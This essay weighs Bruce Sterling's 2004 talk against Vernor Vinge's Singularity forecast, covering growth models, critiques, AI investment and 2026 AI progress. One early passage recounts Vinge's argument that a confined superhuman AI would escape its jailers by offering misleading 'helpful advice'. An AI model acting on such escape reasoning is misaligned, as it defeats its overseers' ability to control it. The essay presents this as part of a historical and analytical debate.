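# Bruce Sterling's 2004 talk against the Singularity, and how it has held up

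## Vinge's 1993 forecast and Sterling's 2004 talk

The Singularity is Vernor Vinge's name for the point when technology creates an intelligence greater than human. He argued that the models people use to think about the future would stop working after that. In a 1993 essay, Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, predicted that the Singularity would probably happen between 2005 and 2030. On June 11, 2004, another science fiction writer, Bruce Sterling, argued against the idea in a public lecture in San Francisco titled *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole*. Sterling was also a technology journalist and had edited *Mirrorshades* (1986), the anthology that brought cyberpunk science fiction to a wide audience.

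Sterling's host was the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that the writer Stewart Brand, the computer designer Danny Hillis and the musician Brian Eno founded in 1996. Its main project is a mechanical clock that should keep time for 10,000 years. Hillis had the idea after noticing that people talked about the year 2000 when he was a child and still did three decades later, so the future had shrunk by a year every year of his life. In *The Foundation*, the group's 2002 statement of purpose, Brand listed the acceleration of technology among the likely causes of this short attention span. The foundation's monthly lectures began in late 2003. According to its *Seminars About Long-term Thinking*, they aimed to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare."

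Vinge's forecast is awkward for an organization devoted to long-term thinking because it makes short-sightedness look reasonable. If nobody can model the world after 2030, a plan for the year 3000 is wasted effort. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the clock, Brand worried that the prospect alone leads people to treat anything decades away as unknowable and haste as a virtue, even if the Singularity never comes. He assumed that humanity would "dodge it or finesse it." In his own talk in the series, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) granted that a Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition," and he devoted the talk to futures without one.

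### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the meeting was meant to stimulate thinking about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge, one of four keynote speakers, said that the human era would probably end within a few decades.

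Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and surpass people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. The interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, though the first three all depend on better computer hardware and so could stall together. He thought intelligence amplification, his term for extending human minds with networks and interfaces, was very likely an easier route than artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He judged the Internet to be progressing fastest of all the projects he listed.

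Vinge based his dates largely on progress in hardware. Computer performance had grown at a steady rate for decades, and he thought it probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers matched the raw power of the brain. At a 1992 workshop he described, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and the majority expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If performance doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years and a ten-billionfold gap in about sixty-six. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after the hardware had gone well past parity.

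The essay gives two time frames, which readers often conflate. In the abstract, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years," or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the body, he wrote that superhuman intelligence would itself be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added a more careful statement: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That range, Vinge's window, is the better test of the forecast because it has fixed ends, though Vinge said only what would surprise him and gave no probability. As of December 2026, the thirty years have passed and the window has four years left.

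Vinge took his argument for why the arrival of one superhuman mind would matter so much from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes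 that each machine's extra skill as a designer outweighs the extra difficulty of the next improvement.

Vinge added a reason to expect the change to be fast. Animals adapt at roughly the pace of natural selection. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and minds that ran the same experiments faster still would be as far from people as people are from animals. He also thought Good worried too little about control, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In 1993 he wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the change, or a day or two. He later allowed for a wider range of speeds. In slides for a talk to software engineers, Vinge (2005) distinguished a "hard takeoff," which takes days or hours, from a "soft takeoff," which takes years and might leave time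 to plan.

The essay's strongest claim is that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else makes the advance first. Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and feared it. He thought competition would also defeat attempts to restrain the machines with rules, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the version without them. He expected physical confinement to fail because the machine would think so much faster than its captors. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Five years of the prisoner's planning would fit into less than three minutes of the jailers' time, and the prisoner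 would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might not be possible. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against machine minds, and the brain might be too powerful for computers to match. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further progress required. Computers would be impressive but would never develop minds. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed." Sterling later used that phrase against him.

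Vinge also described what people should see on the way, which is useful because anyone can look for these symptoms without waiting for the event:

- Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and truly productive work would fall to a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity.
- The old predictions of real technological unemployment would finally come true.
- Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. Vinge's own impression was that the lag had dropped from decades to about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age.
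- The decisive step would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters."

Vinge held to the forecast after Sterling's talk but changed how he presented it. In the 2005 slides he warned against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated," and offered the Singularity as one of four scenarios. He still thought it was the most likely non-disastrous scenario, and he said so again in 2007.

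### The Singularity and general acceleration

An older idea goes by the same name. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician who helped to found modern computing, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, that progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which people could no longer live as they had before. The remark concerns the acceleration of technology as a whole and does not mention machines that think.

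Vinge observed in the essay that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." He made the same point in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, where he said that the fundamental cause of the Singularity is technology creating something smarter than human.

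General acceleration and superhuman intelligence could each happen without the other. Medicine, transport and communications could improve faster every year even if no mind was cleverer than a person, and one laboratory could build a superhuman mind while the roads and pipes outside stayed as they were. Several of Sterling's objections apply to only one of these two developments. His remark that computer networks had sped up wildly and water networks had not is a good point against general acceleration, but it has very little bearing on whether anyone will build a superhuman intelligence by 2030.

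Some of the trouble comes from the word "singularity", which in mathematics often means a point where a quantity becomes infinite and in physics means the center of a black hole, where the known laws fail. In his 2005 slides, Vinge said he meant a place where the rules change profoundly and what follows is harder to predict than the results of earlier technologies, though not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

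### The talk and its record

Sterling spoke at Fort Mason in San Francisco. A 76-minute recording survives, listed on the audio site LearnOutLoud as *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity*, but no full transcript seems to exist. The main written record is Brand's *Bruce Sterling* (2004), a summary of roughly a thousand words that he posted on the Long Now site three days after the lecture. Most quotations from the talk come from this summary, which mixes quotation and paraphrase and leaves out most of what Sterling said. Listeners have also transcribed fragments, including a passage in the blog post *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling* in which he mocks novelists for using a past Singularity as a supply of "plot coupons," much as Homer used the gods at Troy. The tone was comic and meant to provoke. One commenter in MetaFilter's *The passage of time is flicking dimly up on the screen*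 (2004) remembered Sterling setting out to "troll a room full of cyberpunk fans."

Brand's summary introduces the Singularity as shorthand for the runaway acceleration of technology, which is von Neumann's idea more than Vinge's. The sentence it quotes as von Neumann's is not the one in Ulam's obituary of him. Brand also dates Vinge's concept to 1984, but Vinge gave earlier dates. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* his first attempt at the subject in print. In the *Locus* interview, he traced the term to a 1982 panel discussion. Brand's date may come from the stories of 1984 to 1986 that he discussed in his 1999 chapter. The *Omni* piece already compares the coming change to the center of a black hole, the image in Sterling's title.

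According to Brand's report of the talk, Sterling treated the Singularity both as a real threat and as a fantasy that deserved to be taken apart. He called it a dated end-of-history notion, complained that its believers never define "intelligence," and said that it had no business model. He named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as precedents. He sorted people's reactions into five kinds, from indifference to what he called the resistance, whose best-known member was the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy favored relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of technologies too dangerous to develop, and Sterling had some sympathy with him. Sterling guessed that if a Singularity did come, there would be several Singularities on different schedules, the people living afterward would find most things banal, and everyone would still die. He listed ways a society might slow one down, from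 a Nobel Prize for scientific restraint to a world police state. He complimented Vinge by saying that in science fiction it is better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate," and he ended by asking for a vision of the future as a process with no final destination.

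## Is the Singularity a clear idea, and was it overdue in 2004?

Sterling's objections to the idea itself, before any question of money or politics comes up, concern its central term, its timing and its precedents.

### Dividing by zero

Sterling blamed the Singularity on "sci-fi handwaving around this magic term 'intelligence.'" People who fail to define their terms, he said, can easily "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed." His premises are that believers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that nobody has said what that quantity is. If both are true, the runaway growth may come from how people set up the problem and have nothing to do with machines.

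A simple equation shows where a zero could get in. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system in some unit, starting at 1, and suppose the system works on improving itself:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here t is time in years and c sets the initial pace, say 0.1 a year. The exponent p combines two opposing effects. A more intelligent system does better research, but the improvements that remain are harder to find.

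| p | Formula for I | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 43 | 180 | 612 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 |

With p = 1, growth is exponential and I stays finite, so "infinite exponential speed" is a contradiction. With p = 2, the denominator is zero in year 10, and Sterling's division by zero does happen. The exponent causes this, and defining intelligence more carefully would not remove it. With p = 0.5, each tenfold gain takes much longer than the one before, and there is no intelligence explosion.

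The lack of a definition causes a different problem. Measuring the machines in the p = 2 case with a new unit, J = 1 − 1/I, gives J = 0.1t, a straight line that reaches 1 in year 10. The machines are the same, but on this scale they improve at a steady rate. Sterling was right, at least, that unless something fixes the unit, nobody can say whether intelligence is exploding or growing steadily.

The same problem affects some of the arguments against an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and attacked the assumptions about growth. Thorstad began by arguing that sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence. Good ideas also get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars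 of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s. Bottlenecks limit growth too, because if nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest does not, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Hardware faces physical limits, such as heat and the size of transistors, which are only about ten atoms wide. Finally, Thorstad cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

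Vinge had already considered a similar point. In slides for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) suggested that the Singularity could fail to happen if "Murphy's Law" beat Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of that power would improve the software by the same fixed amount.

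But "linear" depends on the unit. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad asks anyone who thinks intelligence keeps pace with hardware to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That is fair, but anyone who calls progress in chess linear owes the same kind of explanation.

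Thorstad's warning about extrapolation avoids this weakness because it concerns something people can count. A famous 1960 model of world population, with a curve of the p = 2 kind, implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth had been that fast for much of the century, but it then slowed. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cited has population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

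The argument that ideas are getting harder to find is less decisive than it looks. Thorstad noted that Moore's law held despite an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 because the industry added enough labor and capital to compensate. The industry can't keep adding human researchers forever, but artificial ones are easier to multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines more hardware with better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would take a little over a year before eighteen times as many artificial researchers could be run at the same cost. Part of the growth comes from spending on hardware, so the increase at the same cost may be smaller, and researchers of any kind still have to wait for experiments.

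Copies of one system may also be less useful than the same number of different people. The forum post *rebooting the singularity* announces a paper written with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. A commenter on the post objected that different researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of an AI system are identical. The post's author replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, and that a company hiring real people has to settle for less and less able ones. The commenter answered that a company made up entirely of one engineer's clones would have all of that engineer's blind spots. Neither had data on large numbers of copies.

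The dispute is therefore about the value of p, which economists have begun to estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, accepted that the level of technology "has no natural units" but pointed out that a ratio of two growth rates doesn't need any. The numerator is the growth in AI efficiency, measured by how fast the computing needed for a fixed task falls. Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year. The denominator is the growth of research staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale the ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

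Suppose AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Efficiency then determines how many artificial researchers the hardware can run, and if I stands for total research to date, Tadepalli's ratio takes the place of p. Its value of 1.07 is just above 1, the threshold for explosive growth, but the 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52 includes both growth slower than exponential and growth faster than the p = 2 case. Even a ratio of 1.07 would differ little from exponential growth for a long time. With p = 1.07 and c = 0.1, the denominator reaches zero in year 143, and the first tenfold gain takes 21 years, against 23 for exponential growth.

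To deal with bottlenecks, Tadepalli added a second condition that the share of research tasks AI can do must also grow fast enough. Tadepalli estimated this growth using the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli said the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and for experiments, and either shortage could prevent an explosion.

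Hours of work and units of computing are enough to make the question of an explosion a factual one, even though they don't define intelligence. Vinge's central claim requires even less. In 2007 he defined the Singularity as the arrival of creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension." This requires only a comparison on each dimension, and nothing has to become infinite. For example, we can see that a program beats every human chess player without having a unit of chess ability.

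Sterling's objection therefore works well against confident claims about the speed of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't bear on whether superhuman machines are possible. It also has some force against claims about what such machines could do. Sterling imagined intellectuals telling themselves that "if we smart guys were more like we already are, we'd be godlike." Thorstad likewise asked why a system several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person should have godlike powers. Davidson and his co-author replied to critics like Thorstad by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argued that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

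### "Showing its age"

Sterling said that the Singularity, like most end-of-history notions, was "showing its age." His evidence was that 2005 had almost arrived and the world was still intelligible. But he spoke about six months before the start of the period in which Vinge expected the Singularity, so an ordinary 2004 was consistent with Vinge's prediction. Sterling's argument would have worked better against Good, who had expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

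A more modest version of the objection still holds. People have predicted the end of history many times, and every date so far has passed without it, so a new prediction should be considered unlikely until there is evidence for it. The sensible response is to look for early evidence, and Vinge suggested where to look.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described the signs that would show the Singularity had failed. The root cause would be that nobody learned to "do the software." Writing programs would remain a matter of software engineering. Projects meant to use more powerful hardware would fail more and more spectacularly, and a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers would stop demanding faster chips that they couldn't use, so manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would fail even without an obvious physical barrier.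 The world would end up with very good audio-visual entertainment and very large databases that no software could properly use.

Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams." He pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, wondering where the Singularity was. The scenario was plausible at the time, because Vinge could already point to enormous software failures at the FBI, the tax service and air traffic control.

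Three years later, at a July 2010 conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) said that friends had started asking, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He answered that the Singularity was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, on the schedule he gave in 1993. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and language translation to be "profoundly interesting." He told the researchers in the room that if they failed, the problems they couldn't solve would be "revelations in themselves."

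By December 2026, most of Vinge's signs of failure had not appeared. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies but have not replaced the engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a milestone at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave mid-2028 as his median date for it.

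Vinge's failure scenario begins with demand for hardware drying up, but demand has grown. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Moore's law has slowed, but Thorstad attributed this to energy, cost and the size of atoms.

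Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of new ability. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI system Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. A library of that size is also a very large software project that worked, and Vinge's failure scenario would lead one to expect the opposite.

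The proof also bears on Sterling's own test, which was whether the world was still intelligible. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true before they had a full proof they could read. But they have accepted proofs too long to check by hand since the four-color theorem of 1976, so this is not yet the breakdown of understanding that Vinge had in mind.

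Two months earlier, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The agents proved that blowup can happen under a smooth outside force. Such a blowup is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like the zero denominator in year 10.

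AI systems have also improved quickly on puzzles that people find easy. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like environments, while the best AI systems scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

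These results measure what AI can do at its best, not how reliable it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When the researchers counted a question only if a model was right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately made the test harsh by building it from questions that some model had already missed. Even so, Vinge's definition requires machines to surpass people in every dimension, and by that standard the Singularity has not happened.

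Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The group sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

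The main evidence Lifland and colleagues give is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was under 4 percent. The surprise is a reason to take the evidence seriously, but it also means that the model behind their earlier forecasts was badly off, and their new forecasts depend heavily on an uncertain figure for one company.

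The group's forecasts have also been too early before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, their widely read 2025 scenario. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil traced the disagreement to whether AI systems with a fixed pool of computing power and data could keep improving themselves through many orders of magnitude before the process stalls, which is again a question about p.

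Full automation arriving only in 2040 would not by itself prove Vinge wrong, because a machine could surpass people intellectually years before machines do all human work. The views of Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the discussion, show how mixed the evidence is. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030 but maintained that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

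### The bomb, LSD and computer viruses

Sterling's three precedents each had something in common with a Singularity. The bomb arrived suddenly and seemed to open a new era. LSD feels world-changing to the person who takes it. Viruses multiply exponentially across the net. But Sterling said that by 2004 LSD was "pretty much gone" and the bomb had "blended in with other tools and problems." He implies that a Singularity would also cause great excitement and then become an ordinary part of the world.

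These examples are good lessons about hype and runaway growth. A computer virus spreads exponentially only until it runs out of vulnerable computers. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb also grows exponentially, until the explosion scatters the fuel. People on LSD can feel they have had a revelation when they haven't, so the feeling is poor evidence of a real one.

The bomb is weaker evidence that societies absorb dangerous inventions. In his 2007 talk, Vinge said that people forget how narrowly the world got through the years between 1970 and 1990, when countries might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days. He thought that a return to that kind of standoff was very plausible and could destroy civilization. If he was right, luck may be a large part of why societies absorbed the bomb.

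The larger problem is that none of Sterling's precedents can do research. A bomb cannot design a better bomb, and a computer virus that has copied itself a million times is no better at programming than the original. Good's argument depends entirely on the machine being able to design a better successor. Comparing such a machine with ordinary tools assumes that it would remain a tool, which Vinge denied.

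Vinge preferred comparisons from biology. In 2005, he listed the printing press, agriculture and fire as possible parallels, but said the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest. By 2010, he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a closer parallel. In that explosion, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex new life forms appeared over millions of years, and he thought the coming era could produce as much variety in decades. Several routes to superhuman intelligence might succeed at once, in his view, and produce many kinds of mind, unless the first arrivals blocked the rest.

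These comparisons include the appearance of new kinds of creature with abilities of their own, which Sterling's leave out. But each event happened only once and took far longer than any period Vinge was forecasting, so the comparisons don't help predict when the Singularity would happen. They also depend on the assumption that the machines will be more like a new species than a new tool, just as Sterling's examples depend on the opposite assumption.

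Inventions that speed up research are a fairer comparison. The printing press and the computer both sped it up without causing runaway progress, because people still had to do the rest of the work. AI in late 2026 belongs in this group even if METR is right about Anthropic, since the company still relies on human researchers. How long that lasts depends on how much research needs people. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of AI's time horizon lets it take over about 60 percent of the remaining work that only people could do, so the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

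## Who would pay for superhuman AI, and who could slow it?

Research continues only while someone pays for it and nobody stops it. Sterling doubted that anyone would pay for a Singularity, and he thought its believers were too passive to bring one about. In *One for the Copper Tops*, a MetaFilter thread from September 2004, a listener who posted as lodurr took the talk's main point to be that a Singularity can come about only if many people and institutions allow it.

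### "No business model"

In 2004, Sterling said the Singularity felt like an idea from the dot-com bubble, the 1990s boom in which investors paid high prices for Internet companies that had no way to make money. He went further in January 2013, when the website Edge (2013) asked writers and scientists what people should worry about. Sterling answered that no major power group wanted to provoke a Singularity and that "nobody who matters sees any reason to create one." Google had just hired the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Sterling called the idea's chief evangelist. Sterling described the position as a straight engineering job and wrote that Google, "a firmly commercial enterprise," would not finance a cataclysm that ended the human era. He also thought machines were no closer to self-awareness than they had been in the 1960s, and he told readers to worry about a Singularity no more than they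 would about Martian tripods landing.

Critics replied within weeks. In *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, Dvorsky (2013) thought it was no coincidence that Google had hired Kurzweil. The article cited a researcher's estimate that replacing keyword search with real question-answering would be worth about a trillion dollars. Dvorsky also expected the American military to want such systems before its rivals had them. The article quoted the journalist Kevin Drum, who wrote that a Singularity would be "a natural evolution of AI" and would not need its own business model.

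Drum's reply matters most. Sterling was asking who would buy a finished Singularity, but a company that pays for a better programming assistant also pays for a step toward superhuman AI, whatever its managers think of that goal. If each step earns back its cost, development can continue all the way to superhuman AI even if nobody wants that result.

Sterling was also unlucky with his example. According to Cade Metz's history of the field, *Genius Makers* (2021), Google had won an auction in December 2012, at a price of $44 million, for a company that consisted of the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. In January 2014, a year after Sterling's answer, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build general AI.

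In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. Even the *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually at about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

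Investment is larger still. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, expect to spend up to $828 billion on data centers, chips and other infrastructure in 2026. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense.

Some of the people in charge of this money openly want superintelligence. In *Reflections* (January 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word." Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs later that year. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's company and later a founder of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said it would have only one product. The company raised $1 billion three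 months later, although it had nothing to sell and, by ordinary standards, no business model.

Sterling could fairly answer that none of these people propose to end the human era. They expect to control the machines and sell the machines' work. But this answer makes his objection about intentions, and Vinge never said that anyone would intend the outcome; he imagined that it would surprise researchers.

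The remaining doubt is whether AI will earn back what companies are spending on it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle plan to invest about eight times as much in 2026 as the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The comparison is rough, because the five also invest in other businesses and earn AI revenue of their own. All but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. By Bloomberg's count, the five have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, including leases of up to 30 years (The Next Web, October 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*).

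A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Luu reports in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Alphabet made an operating profit of $80 billion in the first half of 2026 and Meta made $42 billion. Accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it will be used, but the company pays the cash during construction. Alphabet and Meta could restore their cash flow by building less, though the long leases make that harder every year.

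The larger risk comes from borrowing. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The Bank expects the biggest data center companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If chipmakers and data center operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

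Sterling's comparison with the dot-com bubble may therefore still prove right. But the Internet kept growing after that bubble burst, partly on cables that bankrupt companies had laid. An AI crash would leave fewer chips for training and experiments, which could easily delay superhuman AI past 2030, the end of Vinge's window, but the crash would not show that nobody wanted to build it.

### Were the believers passive?

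Sterling compared the Singularity's proponents to virus writers, who were loosely organized, passionate and basically gentle. He said the proponents "don't have to work very hard" because a smooth curve on a graph had mesmerized them. They saw no need to motivate voters, raise funds or persuade the press, since they expected to be superhuman soon. He was joking when he added that the police could easily round them up, but his charge of passivity was serious.

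It was already only partly true in 2004. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had helped start a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute in 2000. The believers' fundraising became much more important in 2010. According to Metz, DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to that year's Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in the idea, largely to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who helped fund the event. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Legg had already studied the subject as a researcher, in a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). In a February 2023 post on Twitter, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky was one of the best-known opponents of building superhuman AI.

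A few believers did what Sterling said they would neglect, supplying founders and early money when few other investors took general AI seriously. Most of the later money came from companies that wanted products.

Vinge thought that reaching a Singularity mostly didn't depend on people believing in it. In his 2010 talk, he said that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the various routes to one, "many of them not even knowing they are part of the enterprise." An engineer who improves machine translation, for example, can contribute without ever having heard of the idea.

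If Vinge was right, stopping the Singularity would mean supervising a large part of science and engineering. But by 2026 the most advanced AI depended on a few companies with enormous data centers, which need land, electricity, loans and permits. The spending on these data centers counts against Sterling's business-model objection, but it also supports the point lodurr took from the talk, that many institutions have to let this happen and can see what they are being asked to allow.

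This advantage may not last. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is that the computing needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if chip prices stayed the same, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $10 million in five years. Governments might still be able to watch the few companies with the most powerful systems, but they would find it much harder to keep others from getting systems with a given level of ability.

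### Five reactions

Sterling sorted people by how they responded to the prospect of a Singularity:

- Most people didn't know about it and didn't care.
- "Superbian" transhumanists hoped to become superhuman. (*Superbia* is Latin for pride.)
- Passive believers waited for it to happen to them, in what he called the Rapture of the Nerds.
- "Terrified handflapping apocalypse millennialists" expected a catastrophe.
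- The resistance, with Bill Joy as its model, wanted to give up selected technologies.

Most of this is caricature, but Sterling made one checkable claim. He said the frightened group was dwindling because its members were too fashionable to stay scared of the same apocalypse for long.

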